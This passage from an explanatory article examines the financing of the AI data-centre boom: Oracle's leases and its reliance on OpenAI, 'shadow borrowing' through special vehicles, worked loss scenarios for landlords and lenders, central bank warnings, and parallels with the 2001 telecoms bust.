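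One reason for optimism is that Anthropic's computing costs have fallen quickly relative to its revenue, from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later. According to Zinner, Anthropic attributes this to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had booked in advance. More than 1,900 customers spent at least $1 million with Anthropic in the year to September, and about 250 spent at least $10 million.

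The same fixed costs would hurt Anthropic if growth stopped. If it had $100 of revenue and $55 of fixed computing costs, a 20% fall in revenue would raise computing's share of revenue from 55% to 69%. Kahn puts this risk at the centre of the pessimistic case because Anthropic would have to keep paying for computing even if its customers switched to OpenAI, Google or freely available models. Deutscher notes that Google's newest model beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks.

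Losing customers to a rival would hurt Anthropic more than the cloud companies as a group. If a business switches from Claude to Google's Gemini, its money still helps pay for data centres, though perhaps not the ones Amazon built for Anthropic. A price war would be worse for all of them, because users could do more with AI while paying less for it. If prices halve, customers have to use twice as much to keep revenue level, and that extra use takes more computing unless the models become more efficient.

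The research firm Gartner expects total AI spending to reach $2.52 trillion in 2026, up 44%, according to City AM. That forecast doesn't show whether revenue is catching up, because much of the total is the industry's own spending on servers and other infrastructure, which future revenue has to cover.

Analysts have raised their spending forecasts much faster than their revenue forecasts. According to 虎嗅网's account of Morgan Stanley's research, by June 2026 they had raised their estimates of that year's capital expenditure by 139% for Google and 170% for Oracle, but had raised their revenue estimates by only a small fraction as much. Optimists can argue that 2026 spending was never meant to produce 2026 revenue, but that argument will be weaker by 2028, when most of the equipment should be running. 陈 reported that some institutions warn the market's reaction could cause a recession if the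 expected cash hasn't arrived by then.

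## Who loses money if demand falls short

If AI revenue never covers the cost of the data centres, Alphabet's or Microsoft's shareholders could lose a great deal without either company missing a payment. Losses are more likely to spread when a weaker company rents a data centre from a landlord that borrowed to build it.

### The warning about "shadow borrowing"

*Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, by Egemen Eren, Ingomar Krohn and Karamfil Todorov (2026), describes how such losses could reach outside lenders. The three are economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. They published it in March 2026 as a short box in the bank's quarterly review, and the views in it are their own.

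The economists found that the large cloud companies issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, most of them maturing in more than five years. The price of insuring the companies' debt rose, especially for those with lower credit ratings. They attributed the increase to the amount of new debt and to doubts about whether the projects would pay off.

The companies also raised money through separate vehicles, often with private credit firms, whose funds lend to businesses in place of banks. The BIS economists describe an arrangement much like Meta's Louisiana venture. The technology company usually takes a minority stake in the vehicle, signs a long lease or promises to buy computing capacity, and may add guarantees. The vehicle then uses the rent to pay its lenders.

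The economists call this "shadow borrowing" because it works much like debt. They see three ways trouble could spread. A vehicle may struggle to replace a loan that falls due, private credit funds may cut lending just when borrowers need it most, and lenders may call on the guarantees. Banks are also exposed because they provide credit lines to the vehicles.

The box explains the mechanism but gives no total for the vehicles' debts. Its figures cover bonds and the cost of insuring them. The term also fits only part of the $3.2 trillion, since an ordinary chip order involves no vehicle and no lender relying on rent for repayment.

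### From OpenAI to the landlords' lenders

Oracle, its landlords and their lenders can all depend on one customer, OpenAI. OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, Oracle pays landlords for data centres, and the landlords repay the lenders that financed construction.

OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth about $300 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the contract would run for about five years from 2027, which works out at about $60 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue in September 2026 was almost $50 billion by its own definition, so it would need much higher sales, or investors' money, just to pay Oracle.

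Oracle's leases that had not yet started totalled $288 billion by 31 August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). TechRadar quotes a filing from late 2025 that gives terms of 15 to 19 years for leases then worth $248 billion.

If a lease and a five-year customer contract start together, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the rent is due after the contract ends. Oracle then needs OpenAI to renew or another customer to take over. CoStar, a property data company, reported that some analysts considered the leases too risky because a downturn could leave Oracle with space it didn't need.

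Oracle also has to equip the buildings. *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026) reported that Oracle's capital expenditure in the year to May was $5.7 billion above its own forecast. In the following quarter, capital expenditure was $28.5 billion, $5.4 billion more than Oracle's operations brought in, even counting $11.4 billion that customers paid in advance that quarter. Without those payments, the gap would have been $16.8 billion.

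These advance payments move some of the risk to customers. According to Wallstreetcn's report on Oracle's September earnings call, the company signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter that need no extra funding from Oracle. But it still depends on its existing orders. Oracle expects to turn half of its $664 billion backlog into revenue within three years, an average of about $110 billion a year. It forecasts total revenue of at least $90 billion for the year to May 2027.

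The landlords and their lenders disclose less. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that banks led by JPMorgan Chase and Japan's MUFG were arranging $38 billion of debt for campuses that Vantage Data Centers was developing for Oracle in Texas and Wisconsin. Banks that arrange such loans often sell parts of them, so the arrangers' names don't show who would bear a loss today.

Oracle's $288 billion of rent could support roughly $130 billion of borrowing by its landlords. This assumes that the rent is spread evenly over 17 years, the landlords borrow at 7%, and lenders want the rent to be 25% more than the loan payments. The true figure could be lower, because some of the commitments are for cloud capacity rather than buildings.

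### Three ways demand could fall short

A hypothetical data centre shows who would lose in each case. The landlord spends $10 billion on the building, using $2 billion of its own money and an $8 billion loan at 7%, repaid in equal instalments over 15 years. A cloud company rents the building for 15 years and fills it with $20 billion of chips. It needs $5 billion a year to recover the cost of the chips over five years with an 8% return. An AI developer signs a five-year contract for all the computing capacity.

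| Yearly payment | Amount ($bn) |
|---|---|
| AI developer to cloud company | 7.2 |
| Cloud company's cost of chips | 5.0 |
| Cloud company's power and staff | 0.6 |
| Cloud company to landlord | 1.1 |
| Landlord to lenders | 0.88 |

In a normal year the cloud company keeps $0.5 billion and the landlord $0.22 billion.

#### Demand arrives two years late

If the developer has a take-or-pay contract, it loses first. It owes $14.4 billion over the two years for computing it can't yet sell, and has to raise the money from investors or take it from its other business. The cloud company, the landlord and the lenders still get paid as long as the developer's money lasts.

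If the developer can postpone the start of its contract, the cloud company loses first. It owes $2.2 billion in rent for a building with no customer. If it has already installed the chips, it also has $10 billion in chip costs to recover, and the chips will be two years old when the customer arrives. A cloud company that orders chips only after a customer has a firm start date avoids most of this loss.

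Construction delays cost the landlord money instead, because rent generally starts only after it hands over the building. Until then, interest on the $8 billion loan comes to about $560 million a year. When analysts asked Oracle in September about possible delays in New Mexico and Wisconsin, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said neither site would affect the company's forecasts for the year, according to Wallstreetcn.

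#### Rents fall by a fifth

A landlord with a long fixed lease loses nothing at first if market rents for data centres fall, because its tenant keeps paying $1.1 billion. The landlord loses when the lease ends and the next tenant pays only $0.88 billion. By then it has repaid its 15-year loan, so its lenders lose nothing. Lenders are more exposed if the lease is shorter than the loan. After a five-year lease, for example, the landlord would still owe ten years of payments, and the new rent would only just cover them. If rents fell by 30% rather than 20%, the lenders would be about 12% short each year.

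Lenders are worse off if the loan falls due in one sum. Suppose the landlord still owes $8 billion when the lease ends, and falling rents have cut the building's value from $10 billion to $8 billion. A new lender that finances 80% of a building's value will offer $6.4 billion, so the landlord must find the other $1.6 billion or default. The BIS economists describe this refinancing pressure, which can come much sooner under a four-year lease like Meta's than under one of Oracle's.

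The price of computing could also fall by a fifth, which would hurt the cloud company first. If it sells by the hour, its yearly revenue drops at once from $7.2 billion to $5.8 billion while its costs stay at $6.7 billion. A five-year contract at a fixed price would delay that loss until renewal.

Prices have recently risen. Magouyrk said that Oracle had renewed or resold every chip contract that expired in the quarter to August for 20% more, although most of the chips were at least four years old. Customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's chips. Both figures reflect the current shortage.

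#### One large customer stops paying

If its customer fails, the cloud company loses $7.2 billion a year in revenue and still owes the rent. Because it has already paid for the chips, it will accept a much lower price from a new customer. It would need $1.7 billion a year, or 24% of the old price, to cover rent, power and staff, and 93% of the old price to recover the cost of the chips as well. A rich cloud company can keep paying its landlord while its shareholders absorb the loss. If the customer had paid for the chips in advance, the customer's investors would bear much of that loss instead.

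The landlord and its lenders lose money only if the cloud company can't pay either. Even a long lease then gives them limited protection, because US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt tenant abandon the lease and caps the landlord's claim for future rent. The cap is one year's rent or the rent for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is larger, up to three years' rent. If the tenant in the example failed just after the lease began, the landlord could claim about $2.5 billion of the $16.5 billion still due, and might recover only part of that. The landlord's $2 billion of equity absorbs the first loss on the building, and the lenders bear the rest.

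Losing OpenAI would hurt Oracle much more than any delay would. OpenAI's payments of $60 billion a year would equal two-thirds of the revenue Oracle forecasts for its current year. Oracle could try to find other customers for the buildings, but its credit rating began the year only two steps above junk. Microsoft sells OpenAI almost as much computing but has far more income from other customers.

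### How much outside lenders have at stake

The Federal Reserve's November report puts the largest US banks' AI exposure at close to $1 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), that covers large technology companies, data-centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit and utilities. The total counts each loan in full, whether the borrower is Microsoft or a new developer, so it is not an estimate of losses.

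Lichtenberg reported from the same document that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses) and other private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt. Banks are not the main holders of the riskiest debt. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each group holds.

European figures cover private credit as a whole and not only AI. Insurance Journal (2026) gives estimates from the European Central Bank (ECB) for the euro area:

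| Investor | Exposure to private credit (€bn) | Share of total assets |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 211 | 2.3% |
| Banks | 62.5 | |
| Pension funds | 52 | 1.4% |

Insurers would lose at most 2.3% of their assets even if the AI loans within these sums were a total loss. But the figures leave out bonds and shares, and the same insurers may hold some issued by the same technology companies. Banks also lend to the private credit funds. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) cites an estimate from the Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators, that puts these credit lines at about $220 billion, including undrawn amounts.

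A private credit fund can limit withdrawals when many investors want their money back. The fund then avoids selling loans at low prices, but its investors have to wait for their money or sell other assets. Funds were already limiting withdrawals this autumn, according to Yicai's account of the Fed report, and the share prices of business development companies had fallen. Both would therefore enter an AI downturn with less capacity to lend.

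Some of the losses would fall on the technology industry itself. Chipmakers often guarantee the future value of chips that smaller companies use as security for loans. Bloomberg estimates that guarantees of this general kind, including those from Nvidia and Broadcom, total about $70 billion. If the chips lose value, the chipmaker has to compensate the lender when its own sales are probably falling. The Fed concluded that large technology companies could absorb losses from weaker ones and are more exposed than their balance sheets suggest.

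### What central banks have said

Most central banks have warned about the financing without predicting a crisis. Fed governor Michael Barr said in November that complex financing could make sell-offs worse because "it is hard to know where risk resides". An investor who can't tell which fund holds the bad loans may sell shares in all of them. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh said that staff had begun to model several outcomes for AI, including one in which AI disappoints.

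In a New York Fed survey in September and October, 87% of 23 market contacts named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from half of 20 in the spring. The sample is small, and some of those who named AI were thinking of high share prices rather than debt.

The Bank of England estimated that the large cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). This exceeds the counts of $3 trillion to $3.2 trillion partly because it includes debt the companies have already issued, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The bank said that lower expectations of AI revenue could strain the commitments, and that closer links between markets made it easier for trouble to spread.

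The ECB is most concerned about insurers and pension funds. It warned that they could face losses if private credit funding for AI kept growing, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. It also judged private credit unlikely to threaten the euro area's stability by itself. Morningstar's *ECB Urges Overhauls to Protect Financial System From AI, Government Debt* (2026) reported that the ECB's vice president, Boris Vujcic, still wants more non-bank finance in Europe, but with new rules to keep it stable.

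### The case that losses would be contained

John Williams, president of the New York Fed, was less concerned. He told Reuters in the summer that companies with high earnings were managing the increase in borrowing, and that he was "not as worried about the financial stability from the leverage right now" (The Star, *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, calculated that the data-centre boom was less than half the size of the US housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of the economy. Apollo arranges financing for AI companies, so it has a financial interest in the boom.

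The largest companies could absorb large losses. Alphabet had $98.5 billion of guarantees in September. Paying every one in full would take less than seven months of its cash from operations. Its loss would be smaller if the guaranteed buildings and contracts were worth anything to anyone else.

The cloud companies could also reuse much of the capacity. Google could run search, video and its own AI models on computers a cloud customer no longer wanted, and build fewer data centres of its own the following year. Oracle has fewer products to fill the space, but it could rent it to a competitor short of capacity. This works well if a single AI developer loses its customers to a rival, because the rival needs more computing. But if demand falls everywhere, all the cloud companies will have spare capacity at the same time.

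If the cloud companies cut new construction to protect their cash, chipmakers, builders and landlords without signed tenants would lose sales they had expected. Some of these suppliers have borrowed to prepare for those sales. Contracts the cloud companies have already signed limit how much of the loss they can pass on this way.

The failure of Oracle's chain alone would be costly for lenders but probably manageable. A 30% loss on the estimated $130 billion would be about $39 billion, or 4% of the large US banks' exposure, and other investors would share it. The bigger danger is that lenders would then refuse to refinance other data centres, including sound ones.

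Shareholders would lose far more than lenders. Morningstar reported that companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November, before prices partly recovered. The Bank of England found that the effect on other markets was limited, even though some hedge funds had made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing. It cautioned that a larger shock could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds.

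### The telecoms bust of 2001

The Fed compared the data-centre boom with the telecoms boom that began in the 1990s. Telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic. Traffic grew quickly, but capacity grew faster and prices collapsed. Global Crossing and WorldCom both filed for bankruptcy in 2002. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers money to buy their products, so they lost both sales and money they had lent. Nvidia could similarly lose sales and have to pay out on its guarantees.

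Today's largest builders are financially much stronger than the telecoms companies were. Many telecoms companies had little income beyond the networks they were building, whereas Alphabet and Meta have large advertising businesses. The Fed noted that strong cash flow had limited the cloud companies' need to borrow until this year. Oracle and the smaller data-centre developers rely more on debt and on a few customers, so they resemble the telecoms companies more closely.

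Much of the fibre laid during the telecoms boom was unused from the start, while customers are now using nearly every chip Oracle can supply. But fibre kept its value better than chips are likely to. Buyers who bought networks cheaply after the bust could wait years for traffic to fill them. A data centre's buildings and power connections might also remain useful that long, but its chips would probably be out of date.
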